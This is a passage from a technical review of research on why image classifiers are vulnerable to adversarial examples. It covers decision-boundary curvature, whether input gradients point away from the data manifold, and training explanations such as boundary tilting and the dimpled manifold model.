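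This matters for the gradient leaking hypothesis, which concerns the gradient at the image. A single gradient can explain why the boundary is close in one direction, but it explains little about how close the boundary is in perpendicular directions.

The result is much weaker on MNIST. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. With perturbations of length 2, the ordinary network's accuracy was 1.8% along the first direction, 48% along the third and 94% along the tenth. The limits on pixel values probably account for part of the difference from CIFAR-10. Paiton and colleagues point out that in two earlier attempts to count adversarial directions, researchers chose perpendicular vectors and then clipped pixel values to the allowed range, which changes the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this on 100 digits, no pair of vectors remained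 exactly perpendicular.

### How the boundary curves

The curvature of a surface in a given direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. A 3,071-dimensional boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, each with its own direction. Paiton and colleagues count a curvature as positive if the boundary curves around the image and negative if it curves away. They trained networks with smooth units because rectified linear units would make the boundary flat except at creases.

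Every boundary point examined had both positive and negative curvatures. In the ordinary networks, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative, so the region of the wrong class bulges towards the image. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images, and more curved along the adversarial directions than along random ones.

Bell and colleagues found signs of a similar shape by adding random noise to images. They measured the largest standard deviation of noise at which an image keeps its label at least 70% of the time. For the ImageNet network VGG16, this averaged 0.0146 for photographs of goldfinches and 0.0011 for adversarial versions of them. Some of this gap may arise because an attack can stop just past the boundary. But near a flat boundary, the tolerated noise would be about 1.9 times the distance to the boundary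 on either side, so it should rise as fast after the crossing as it fell before. On the path that Bell and colleagues plotted, the tolerated noise dropped at the crossing, which they took as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the original class. Noise easily carries a point out of a bulge. Even a slight average curvature can matter, because in ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 3.9.

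Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies used incorrect formulas for curvature. They tested two of these formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of 150. That formula includes a projection that works only if the gradient has length 1. A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues had an average error of 0.1. Nine correct curvatures and one extra zero would produce this error, so the flaw would be negligible in 3,072 dimensions.

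Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, measured the amount of boundary near the data instead of its curvature. They scattered random points and counted how many changed label after a tiny sign step, since a more folded boundary passes close to more points. Among convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the more accurate networks had smaller boundaries. But a simpler boundary doesn't always go with higher accuracy. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter, but their ResNet-50 was less accurate on ordinary images with it (91%) than without it (95%).

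The flattening was strongest close to the images, and the training method affected curvature far more than the architecture did. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a similar change in the network's output. The relative rate at which the gradient changes, which limits how sharply surfaces of equal output can curve, fell from 74 in an ordinary network to 1.7 in one trained on SuperDeepFool's perturbations. The adversarially trained network's boundary is also farther away, at a median distance of about 1.01 instead of 0.09. Multiplying each rate by the corresponding distance gives 6.7 for the ordinary network and 1.7 for the adversarially trained one, so the gradient is steadier on the way to the boundary even though the distance is greater.

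A steadier gradient should make DeepFool more accurate, and the lengths of its perturbations suggest that it does. DeepFool's median perturbation was 3.4 times as long as SuperDeepFool's on an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet, but only 1.7 times as long on an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

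## Do the input gradients of trained networks point away from the data?

The input gradients of ordinarily trained networks lie mostly outside the few hundred directions in which images vary most. This is weak evidence for gradient leaking, because a random direction also lies mostly outside them. Two research groups found gradients or perturbations on CIFAR-10 that point away from the data more than a random direction does, but on handwritten digits, faces and ImageNet photographs, the gradient is closer to the data than a random direction is. Even a gradient no further from the data than a random direction can make a network fragile, because the distance to the nearest error depends on the angle between the gradient and the data, whatever the cause of that angle.

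### The PCA proportion

To measure a leak, researchers need to know the tangent space at each image, and nobody has an exact description of it. Li and colleagues replace it with the main directions of the whole dataset. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction v₁ in which the images vary most, then the direction v₂ perpendicular to v₁ in which they vary most, and so on up to v_D, where D is the number of values in an image. The PCA proportion of a gradient g is the share of its squared length that lies in the first d of these directions:

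α_d(g) = [(g · v₁)² + … + (g · v_d)²] / ‖g‖²

α_d rises from near 0 to exactly 1 as d goes from 1 to D. If we treat the first d directions as the tangent space, √α_d is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that space. In the earlier two-pixel example, the leaky gradient (1, 28.6) has α₁ = 1/(1 + 28.6²) ≈ 0.0012. Its square root is about 0.035, the cosine of 88 degrees.

The random baseline for α_d is d/D, which is 0.5 in the two-pixel example. The value of 0.0012 is far below this, so the gradient points much more strongly in the normal direction than a random vector typically would.

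### Gradients on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues trained a DenseNet and a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and reported α_d, averaged over the dataset, for d = 300 and d = 800. The difference between the two averages shows how much of the gradient lies between those values of d.

| Directions, by variance | Images | Random direction | DenseNet gradient | Wide-ResNet gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 300 | 96.85% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
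| 301 to 800 | 2.55% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 29.6% |
| 801 to 3,072 | 0.60% | 74.0% | 72.7% | 64.8% |

Both gradients point more along directions in which the images vary little than a random direction does. The DenseNet's gradient is at an angle of 78 degrees to the 300 main directions, compared with 72 degrees for a random direction.

The preference disappears at d = 800. The DenseNet's α₈₀₀ is 0.273, slightly above the baseline of 0.260, and the Wide-ResNet's is 0.352. So whether the gradients point away from the data on CIFAR-10 depends on how many directions we count as belonging to the data.

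The gradients are most concentrated, relative to chance, in directions 301 to 800 (the middle row of the table), where the images vary slightly. They don't favour the 2,272 directions in which the images hardly vary at all. A network that relied on small-scale features would produce this pattern, because a direction can't help predict anything unless the images vary along it.

Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a first-order effect, meaning that the slope at the image already determines the direction of the attack. They infer this from the close match in α_d between these gradients and the smallest perturbations. But two vectors can have the same α_d without being parallel, so the match is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of the angle between them.

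### The leak during training

Li and colleagues also tracked α₃₀₀ and α₈₀₀ during training, over about 300 epochs (passes through the data) for the DenseNet and 200 for the Wide-ResNet. Before training, little of the gradient lay in the main directions. The share was highest after the first epoch and then fell. They attribute the fall to networks learning small-scale features after large ones.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, found a similar rise and fall on handwritten digits. They divided the length of the gradient's tangent part by the gradient's full length, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space. The random baseline for this ratio is √(k/D) for a k-dimensional manifold. The ratio was at the baseline before training, rose in the first steps, and fell partway back as the network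 fitted the labels more closely.

By the end of training, the CIFAR-10 gradients fall below the random baseline for 300 directions, while the digit network's gradient has a cosine of 0.31, about three times its baseline of 0.1. So even when the leak grows during training, the gradient can still end up closer to the data than a random direction would be.

### Tangent spaces from an autoencoder

Shamir and colleagues estimated a tangent space for each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. They increased each number in the code slightly, reconstructed the image, and recorded how the reconstruction changed. These changes span the estimated tangent space, which had 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet.

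They then attacked ordinary classifiers and divided the l2 length of each perturbation by the length of its tangent part. A larger ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. A random direction has a ratio of about √(D/k).

| Dataset | Perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 |

Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations are closer to perpendicular to the data than chance would predict, and the difference is small (79.7 degrees, compared with 78.2 by chance). On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations lean towards the data. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can separate its digits well.

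Their experiments with artificial data give clearer evidence that gradients tend to point away from the data. They trained one two-layer network on points along a line in a plane, and another on points in a flat sheet inside a cube. At the data points, the gradients were almost perpendicular to the line and the sheet. A random direction would on average have half its squared length along the line, or two thirds along the sheet, so chance can't explain these results.

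### Manifolds from generative models

Bordt and colleagues generated their own digits so that they didn't have to estimate the manifold. They trained a variational autoencoder, which produces new images from random codes, and used it to make a dataset of 32 × 32 digits. Each digit comes from a code of ten numbers, so the dataset lies on a ten-dimensional surface whose tangent spaces can be calculated exactly. For a network with over 99% accuracy on these digits, the cosine was 0.31.

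For CIFAR-10, they passed the real pictures through an autoencoder and trained the classifier on the reconstructions. In a sample of gradients they showed to volunteers, the average cosine was 0.27, compared with about 0.22 for a random direction. The average cosine was also above the random baseline on their other four datasets, which included chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

This seems to conflict with the below-chance results for CIFAR-10, but the training images differ. Unlike real pictures, reconstructions lie exactly on the autoencoder's surface, so they have no small variations outside it for a network to learn from. That may be why gradients tend to point away from the data in networks trained on real pictures but not in a network trained on reconstructions, although the three groups also used different networks and different approximations of the manifold.

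Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured gradients while studying attacks that reconstruct a network's private training faces. They took tangent spaces from the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. This autoencoder describes a 64 × 64 face with 256 numbers. For two ordinarily trained face classifiers, the average cosines between the gradients and the tangent spaces were about 0.15 and 0.175. A random direction would give 0.144, so the first is barely distinguishable from chance.

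Peng and colleagues got similar results with generative adversarial networks, another kind of image generator. In two of these tests, the gradients scored only slightly above the random baselines of 0.090 and 0.058. They also measured a face classifier at several stages of training, and its cosine stayed fairly steady as its accuracy changed. The rise and fall seen on CIFAR-10 and the digits may therefore not occur in every network.

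### Inside a network's embedding space

CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP's embeddings of ordinary and attacked photographs. The attacked photographs' embeddings extended further in the directions in which ordinary embeddings vary least. They also lost more when reduced to the ten main directions of the ordinary embeddings.

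This resembles gradient leaking but is only indirect evidence for it. The attack was designed to change the embedding, so it is unsurprising that the attacked embeddings were unusual. The two groups also differed strongly along the leading 20 directions, as well as the minor ones. Directions in embedding space are not directions in pixel space, so the result doesn't show where the input gradient points.

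Attacked embeddings do not have to be far from ordinary ones either. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues built a detector that flags embeddings far from their nearest ordinary neighbours. On one dataset of captioned photographs, it ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an ordinary one 99.99% of the time. When the attack also tried to keep this distance small, the figure fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

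### Eight ImageNet networks

If gradient leaking makes networks fragile, networks that leak less should need larger perturbations to fool them. Li and colleagues tested this on eight ImageNet networks with the first 1,000 validation images. The first four networks in the table had ordinary training, and the other four included some defence. The values of d keep 90%, 95% and 99% of the variation in the images.

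| Network | α₄₀₀ | α₁₂₄₁ | α₆₃₅₁ | 1 / gradient length | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.333 | 0.115 | 0.199 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.020 | 0.102 | 0.449 | 0.197 | 0.190 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.021 | 0.103 | 0.465 | 0.157 | 0.306 |
| VGG-16 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.628 | 0.272 | 0.262 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on other networks' adversarial examples | 0.037 | 0.146 | 0.559 | 0.264 | 1.084 |
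| Ensemble with a denoiser | 0.014 | 0.060 | 0.314 | 0.248 | 0.540 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 0.145 | 0.284 | 0.588 | 1.535 | 1.952 |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training and denoising layers | 0.152 | 0.296 | 0.612 | 1.743 | 2.332 |
| R² with perturbation length | 0.940 | 0.878 | 0.319 | 0.904 | – |

R² is the share of the variation in perturbation length that a straight-line fit explains. Under the cosine relation, perturbation length should be proportional to √α_d, so the first three columns give R² for √α_d. At d = 400, √α_d predicts perturbation length slightly better than the inverse of the gradient's length does, with an R² of 0.940 against 0.904. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the gradient's direction is a better indicator of robustness than its length.

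Eight networks are too few to support that ranking. The two adversarially trained networks have much higher values than the others in both columns, and a line through two distant groups usually fits well. Without these two, R² falls to 0.60 for √α₄₀₀ and 0.31 for the inverse gradient length. If we also remove the Inception-ResNet-v2, R² for √α₄₀₀ is only 0.03, and the line slopes slightly the wrong way. Among the remaining five, the ensemble with a denoiser has the second-lowest α₄₀₀ but the longest perturbations.

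The result also depends on d. R² is only 0.319 at d = 6,351, where the fragile VGG-16 has the highest α_d of the eight networks. Li and colleagues suggest that the fit worsens because the data manifold has far fewer than 1,241 dimensions. That is plausible, but the theory gives no way to choose 400 in advance, and the best of three fits tends to look better than a single planned test.

Perturbation length also isn't proportional to √α₄₀₀. On average, √α₄₀₀ is about three times as large in the two adversarially trained networks as in the four ordinary ones, but the perturbations are about nine times as long. Even if the cosine relation holds, a smaller leak would explain only a factor of three. The remaining factor of three would have to come from something else, such as a greater distance to the boundary along the manifold.

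All eight networks are above the random baseline. With pictures of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 values), a common input size for ImageNet networks, the baselines are 0.0027, 0.0082 and 0.042 for the three values of d. Inception-v3 has the lowest α₄₀₀, 0.011, which is about four times the baseline. Larger pictures would lower the baseline, and it would reach 0.011 only if the pictures were as small as about 110 × 110 pixels.

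The gradients of the ordinary ImageNet networks have at least 98% of their squared length outside the 400 main directions, but a random direction has 99.7% outside them. Most of the 150,528 directions probably correspond to very fine detail that these networks hardly use, so more of the gradient would lie in the main directions.

### Preference or chance?

The table gives the measurements as shares of squared length, which makes them easier to compare. A share is approximate where the source gives an average cosine or ratio, because squaring an average is not the same as averaging squares.

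| Measurement | Directions counted | Measured share | Random baseline | Measured / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet (Li and colleagues) | 300 of 3,072 | 4.0% | 9.8% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet (Li and colleagues) | 300 of 3,072 | 5.6% | 9.8% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, perturbations (Shamir and colleagues) | 128 of 3,072 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 0.8 |
| Faces, two networks (Peng and colleagues) | 256 of 12,288 | 2.3% and 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.1 and 1.5 |
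| ImageNet, perturbations (Shamir and colleagues) | 3,584 of 150,528 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 reconstructions (Bordt and colleagues) | 144 of 3,072 | 7.3% | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| MNIST, perturbations (Shamir and colleagues) | 16 of 784 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, four ordinary networks (Li and colleagues) | 400 of 150,528 | 1.1% to 2.1% | 0.27% | 4 to 8 |
| Generated digits (Bordt and colleagues) | 10 of 1,024 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10 |

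For the artificial line and sheet, and for real CIFAR-10 pictures but no other image dataset, the gradient or perturbation points away from the data more than a random direction would. In the other cases, it is nearly perpendicular to the data mainly because almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a surface with so few dimensions.

All these measurements fit the gradient leaking hypothesis as Li and colleagues state it, since the gradient's tangent part is always much shorter than its normal part. But they don't support the stronger idea that the gradients of trained networks generally point away from the data more than random directions do.

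### How good are the stand-ins?

A high α_d doesn't rule out a leak, because PCA describes a dataset with a single flat subspace, whereas the data manifold curves. If the data lie on a circle, PCA needs two directions to describe them, but the tangent space at each point has only one. A gradient that points straight out from the circle's centre is entirely normal to the data, yet its α₂ is 1.

The 300 main directions of CIFAR-10 are also far more than are needed to describe the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues found that the participation ratio, which counts how many directions carry a substantial part of the variation, was only about 10 for the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class. Li and colleagues point out that the leak may be worse than they measured, because the PCA subspace can be much larger than the manifold.

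That is correct for the absolute size of the leak, but the random baseline shrinks as well. For a 20-dimensional tangent space, the baseline is 0.65%. The gradient would be six times as aligned with the data as a random direction if the DenseNet's whole 4.0% lay in those 20 directions, and perfectly perpendicular to the data if none of it did. The below-chance result on CIFAR-10 therefore applies to the main directions of the dataset, and the result could be different for the true tangent space.

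An autoencoder can follow the curve of the manifold, but it also introduces errors. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions of Shamir and colleagues had an average l2 distance of 7.88 from the original pictures, which is a typical error of 0.14 per value on a scale from 0 to 1 and about 26 times the length of the adversarial perturbations. The tangent space is taken at the reconstruction, so its directions may differ somewhat from those of the tangent space at the real picture. They also trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks.

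Given these errors, a 1.5-degree difference from chance on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger because PCA, a very different method, also gave a below-chance result on that dataset.

### Why chance-level perpendicularity matters

The cosine relation from the first section gives the distance to the nearest error as the distance to the nearest error along the data manifold times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the manifold. If the gradient has no preference for directions normal to the manifold, the cosine is at its chance level of √(k/D), where k is the dimension of the manifold and D is the dimension of pixel space. For a 20-dimensional manifold, this is 0.081 on CIFAR-10 and 0.012 on ImageNet. The nearest error would then be about 12 times closer than the nearest one along the manifold on CIFAR-10, and about 87 times closer on ImageNet.

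Shamir and colleagues tested how much harder it is to attack along the data by comparing an unrestricted attack with one limited to the estimated tangent directions and one limited to the normal directions. The table gives the average distance each restricted attack needed, as a multiple of the unrestricted attack's distance. The predictions follow from the perturbation ratios above if the classifier is linear near the image.

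| Dataset | Tangent only, predicted | Tangent only, measured | Normal only, predicted | Normal only, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 5.70 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The linear predictions are close to the measured results. On CIFAR-10, the unrestricted attack needed a distance of about 0.30 and the tangent-only attack needed 1.87, a ratio of about 6.2 compared with the predicted 5.59. Part of the excess may come from the tangent-only attack's step size, which was 1.2 instead of 0.12, so it could easily overshoot the boundary. Removing the tangent directions made the attack almost no harder, while removing the normal directions made it several times harder.

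Testing the parts of the unrestricted perturbations separately supports the same conclusion. Adding only the tangent part to the image produced 8% of the total change in the scores on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. For a linear classifier attacked along its gradient, these figures would equal the tangent part's share of the perturbation's squared length, which is 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%, respectively.

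But an attack confined to any small set of directions needs a larger perturbation. With a linear classifier, an attack restricted to a random 128-dimensional subspace of CIFAR-10's pixel space would typically need a perturbation 4.9 times as large as an unrestricted one. The measured ratio for the tangent directions was 6.23, only about 27% higher. On MNIST and ImageNet, the tangent directions were easier to attack along than random subspaces of the same size would be. These experiments show that leaving the manifold shortens the attack, but most of the advantage comes from the number of normal directions.

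A random direction has a cosine of 0.31 with the 300 main directions, so chance alone would make the nearest error 3.2 times closer than the nearest one within those directions. The DenseNet's cosine is 0.20, which makes its nearest error 5 times closer. The network's preference for minor directions therefore accounts for a further factor of about 1.6.

The explanation of fragility therefore depends on whether the gradient is at or below chance level. If it is at chance level, training doesn't need to push the gradient away from the data. It only needs to leave the normal part in place, and training on natural images does little to remove that part. Explaining a gradient below chance requires an additional cause, such as small-scale features.

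Chance-level perpendicularity also predicts that larger pictures are easier to attack. Suppose we enlarge every picture eightfold in height and width without adding detail. Each picture then has 64 times as many values, so the l2 distances between pictures grow about eightfold, while the chance-level cosine shrinks eightfold. These effects cancel, so the shortest perturbation keeps the same l2 length. Because that length is spread over 64 times as many values, the typical change to each value is an eighth as large.

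Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels and found that a smaller part of the gradient lay in the tangent space. They trained a different network on the larger digits, so size may not be the only cause. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested the link between input size and adversarial attacks, using image datasets designed to isolate the effect of resolution. Adversarial examples became consistently easier to make as the number of input values grew, across several datasets, architectures and defences. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry itself, the structure of real data or some property of neural networks.

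Salvatore and colleagues propose another geometric account, which does not assume a preference for normal directions. They started from random noise and changed it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. The resulting images had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a maximum of 3,072. A region that extends in so many directions should pass close to almost any image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions.

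The figure of 3,060 is partly due to the search, which starts from noise that already varies in every direction and stops as soon as the network is confident. The simplified model also doesn't explain most of the fragility. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks succeed with perturbations of length 0.1 to 0.3.

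## What in training might turn the gradient away from the data?

Training can turn the gradient away from the data in at least two ways. A network can learn to use directions that help predict the label even though images vary little along them, and it can develop a steep slope in directions along which the data don't vary at all. Researchers have produced both effects with altered or artificial data. It is less clear which matters more in networks trained on ordinary images, and published explanations differ on whether longer training makes a network more or less fragile.

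### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) studied linear classifiers, whose gradient is the same at every image and equals the weight vector w. They compared each one with the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its weight vector points from one average to the other. The deviation angle δ of a linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and this direction.

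The deviation angle determines how far the images are from the boundary on average. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, a later article on Tanay's website, derives the relation for two equally common classes with average images i and j:

average distance = ½ × ‖j − i‖ × cos δ

Distances for misclassified images count as negative. If the two averages are 10 units apart, the average distance is 5 for the nearest-centroid classifier and 0.44 for a classifier with a deviation angle of 85 degrees.

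This resembles the cosine relation for gradient leaking but uses a different angle. A weight vector can make a large angle with the line between the averages and still lie in the main directions of the data. The gradient leaks only if the weight vector turns towards directions in which the data vary little.

Tilting a classifier towards a minor direction barely reduces its accuracy. Suppose an image has a component p in a main direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and a component q in a minor direction, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier tilted by an angle θ towards the minor direction has the score p cos θ + q sin θ, which has the same sign as p + q tan θ. At 81 degrees, tan θ is 6.3, so the second term is typically about 0.006, and only images with p very close to zero can change class. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin calculate that increasing the tilt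 from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of 0.2% of the images. If the main direction runs along the line between the class averages, the same increase shrinks the average distance to the boundary to about a sixth.

A linear boundary can tilt until it lies almost along the data. Tanay and Griffin attribute this tilt to overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the training images that don't recur in new ones. They tested this with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers trained to find the widest gap between two classes. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, lets an SVM leave some training images on the wrong side of the boundary.

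In Tanay and Griffin's artificial dataset, the left half of each image was random noise and the right half was all black or all white, depending on the class. The SVM learned to ignore the left half, and its gradient pointed directly from one class to the other. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an error rate below 2.5% on new images. The SVM's deviation angle was 3 degrees with regularisation but 87 degrees without it, when the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise. The perturbations that fooled the unregularised SVM were barely visible and looked like noise, as they do for deep networks.

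They found the same relationship on handwritten 3s and 7s. As they weakened the regularisation, the deviation angle grew from 4 to 83 degrees. Some of this tilt was useful, because the error on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. When they weakened it further, the training error approached zero, the error on new digits rose, and the weight vector tilted towards low-variance directions. It never tilted towards directions in which the digits don't vary at all, since these can't help fit the data.

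*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* explains why the L2 penalty affects the angle. An SVM penalises a training image unless it is on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1/‖w‖ away from it. If ‖w‖ is 0.1, this zone is 10 units wide and may contain all the images. The SVM can then reduce its loss most by increasing the images' average distance from the boundary on the correct side, which brings it closer to the nearest-centroid classifier. If ‖w‖ is 10, the zone is only 0.1 wide, so most images no longer affect the loss and the boundary tilts to fit the few that are still misclassified.

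Regularisation can also prevent the leak that high dimensions would otherwise produce by chance. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the l2 length of the perturbation that fooled an SVM on 99% of them grew from 4.6 to 31. This was roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the perturbation was just as visible as before. If the gradient had leaked at chance level, the length would have stayed constant. The regularised SVM put little weight on the thousands of new directions because they held no new information.

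Tanay and Griffin suggest that a non-linear form of tilting, also due to overfitting, makes deep networks fragile. Deep networks often use L2 regularisation too, but it may not limit their tilt, because the penalty does so only if the classifier works directly on pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits before training so that they varied equally in every direction, the best SVM misclassified only 1.5% of new digits, but changes with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. This is an extreme case, because some of the rescaled directions contained only rounding errors. But it shows that a regularised classifier can do well on new images and still have a severe tilt.

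### Small-scale features

Li and colleagues also attribute the leak to low-variance directions, but in their explanation these directions also help classify new images. Height is such a direction on the wavy curve from the first section, because it varies little but separates the classes perfectly. Li and colleagues assume that networks rely on whichever directions separate the classes best, even if the data vary little along them. Fine textures may play this role in photographs.

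A network's gradient can leak even if the network doesn't favour small-scale features. Suppose two features predict the label equally well, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 0.05. For both to contribute equally to the score, the second must have a weight 20 times as large. The gradient is then (1, 20), which is 87 degrees from the direction in which the data vary most.

In the supplement to their paper, Li and colleagues tested the mechanism by planting small-scale features in CIFAR-10. They made two changes to each image's principal components:

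1. They erased the components from about the 800th onwards.
2. They gave each of the ten classes one of the erased directions, and set that component to a fixed value in every image of the class.

They chose the fixed value to preserve the variance of each of these directions. With ten equally common classes, the value is about 3.3 times the direction's original standard deviation. They did not change the first 800 components, which contain nearly everything a person would see.

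By epoch 190, two kinds of network trained on the altered images had gradients almost entirely in the planted directions and made almost no use of the first 800 directions. Networks can therefore stop using large-scale features if small-scale ones predict the label better.

But the planted features identify the class perfectly, and a linear classifier can use them directly. Small-scale features in real photographs are probably much less reliable, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it contributes to ordinary fragility.

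Li and colleagues found another possible sign of it in networks trained on unaltered images. They measured the gradient's share in each principal direction. On CIFAR-10, on a set of face photographs and for most of their ImageNet networks, this share first rises as the directions' variance falls, then declines. They argue that networks underuse directions with large variance, such as those around the 100th, which should be useful for classification. But the difference in scale alone could produce the rise, because if a network used all directions equally, the gradient's share in each would be inversely proportional to that direction's variance. The decline would begin where the directions stop being useful.

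### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues propose a mechanism that doesn't require the normal directions to contain any information. Their dimpled manifold model describes how the boundary moves during training. In their example of a horizontal sheet with red and blue clusters, the boundary has to pass below the red points and above the blue points.

1. Before training, the boundary has a random orientation. In some places it passes well above the sheet, so the red points there are on the wrong side. In other places it passes well below, and the blue points are on the wrong side.
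2. Training lowers the boundary at the misclassified red points and raises it at the misclassified blue points. Both movements bring it closer to the sheet. Shamir and colleagues call this the clinging phase and expect it to be fast.
3. The boundary then bends slightly to put each cluster on the correct side. This slower stage is the dimpling phase.

A steep vertical slope makes the last step easier. If the score changes by 30 per unit of height, a dimple 0.1 deep gives a point a score of 3. With a slope of 1, the dimple would have to be 3 deep, and the boundary would have to bend sharply between neighbouring clusters. But the steep slope also puts a misclassified input within 0.1 of every point.

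Shamir and colleagues observed this over 200 epochs in two-layer networks trained on a line and on a flat sheet. In both cases, the boundary moved very close to the data in the first few epochs and developed gentle dimples later. All the points in the sheet had the same height, so height could not predict the label. The leak in these networks therefore can't come from small-scale features or from overfitting to small variations in height. They also trained with weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, and it didn't prevent the leak.

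A boundary in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 can't be plotted, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from the test images while training a ResNet-50. The distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated without falling further. This fits their model but is weak evidence for it, because any mechanism that makes a network fragile early in training would produce a similar curve, and the distance doesn't show which way the gradient points. The distance was also small before training began, so the boundary had less far to move toward the images than in the artificial examples. Growing dimples should then slowly push the boundary away from correctly classified images, but the fluctuating curve doesn't clearly show this.

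The machine learning YouTuber Yannic Kilcher disagreed with the first version of the paper by Shamir and colleagues in a June 2021 video, where he presented what he called a "stretchy feature model". He also published his own replication code. The revised paper doesn't cite the video, but it responds to the general view that features explain adversarial examples. Shamir and colleagues call this view complementary to their own. They associate directions off the manifold with features that people don't notice, and directions along it with features that people recognise. They also object that the feature-based view doesn't make clear why some features are more robust than others.

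This reply does not resolve the disagreement. The height of the artificial sheet does not help to predict the label, so it is not a feature in the usual sense. The two views are complementary only if the normal directions of real images contain some information about the label, and in that case the network could have learned to use those directions without any clinging or dimpling.

### On-manifold inseparability

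Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite studies which found that removing unused dimensions with PCA does not make networks robust. They conclude that the low-variance directions that remain also contribute to fragility. They use "off-manifold" for any direction of low variance, whether or not it is useful.

Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and distinguishes most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To classify these insects correctly, the network also has to use a feature with little variance, the presence of a beak. In general, if two classes overlap in the directions where the data varies most, a classifier can separate them completely only by also using directions where it varies little.

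So far this resembles the explanation by Li and colleagues. Haldar and colleagues add that standard training learns the minor directions very slowly. Gradient descent uses the same step size for all the weights, and the step has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. The curvature for each weight depends on the variance of its input, so the loss is nearly flat for weights on low-variance inputs, and small steps make little progress there. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned.

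Suppose two inputs have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so their variances differ by a factor of 100. If each step removes 10% of the remaining error in the first input's weight, it removes 0.1% of the remaining error in the second's. Reducing the error to 1% of its starting value takes 44 steps for the first weight and about 4,600 for the second.

Haldar and colleagues prove results of this kind for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and for two-layer networks without non-linear units. Their data fill two high-dimensional boxes, one for each class, which overlap in the main directions but not in the minor ones. The number of steps needed to learn the minor weights grows with the ratio of the two variances, while the number for the main weights does not depend on it. If the data don't vary at all in the minor directions, learning those weights takes infinitely long. (A theorem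 about non-linear networks, covered in the next section, also relies on weights that training never changes.)

They also prove that the loss can look as though training has finished when it hasn't. It drops quickly to about ν × log 2, where ν measures how much the classes overlap in the main directions. Log 2, or 0.69, is the loss for a fifty-fifty guess, which is the best a classifier can do where the classes overlap without using the minor directions. If the overlap is 1%, the loss quickly reaches about 0.007, and any further reduction depends on the slow weights.

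### Does finishing the training remove the leak?

Haldar and colleagues expect a fully trained network to be robust because logistic loss favours the boundary with the largest margin (the distance from the boundary to the closest training image). But in a linear classifier, a larger margin can come with a larger leak.

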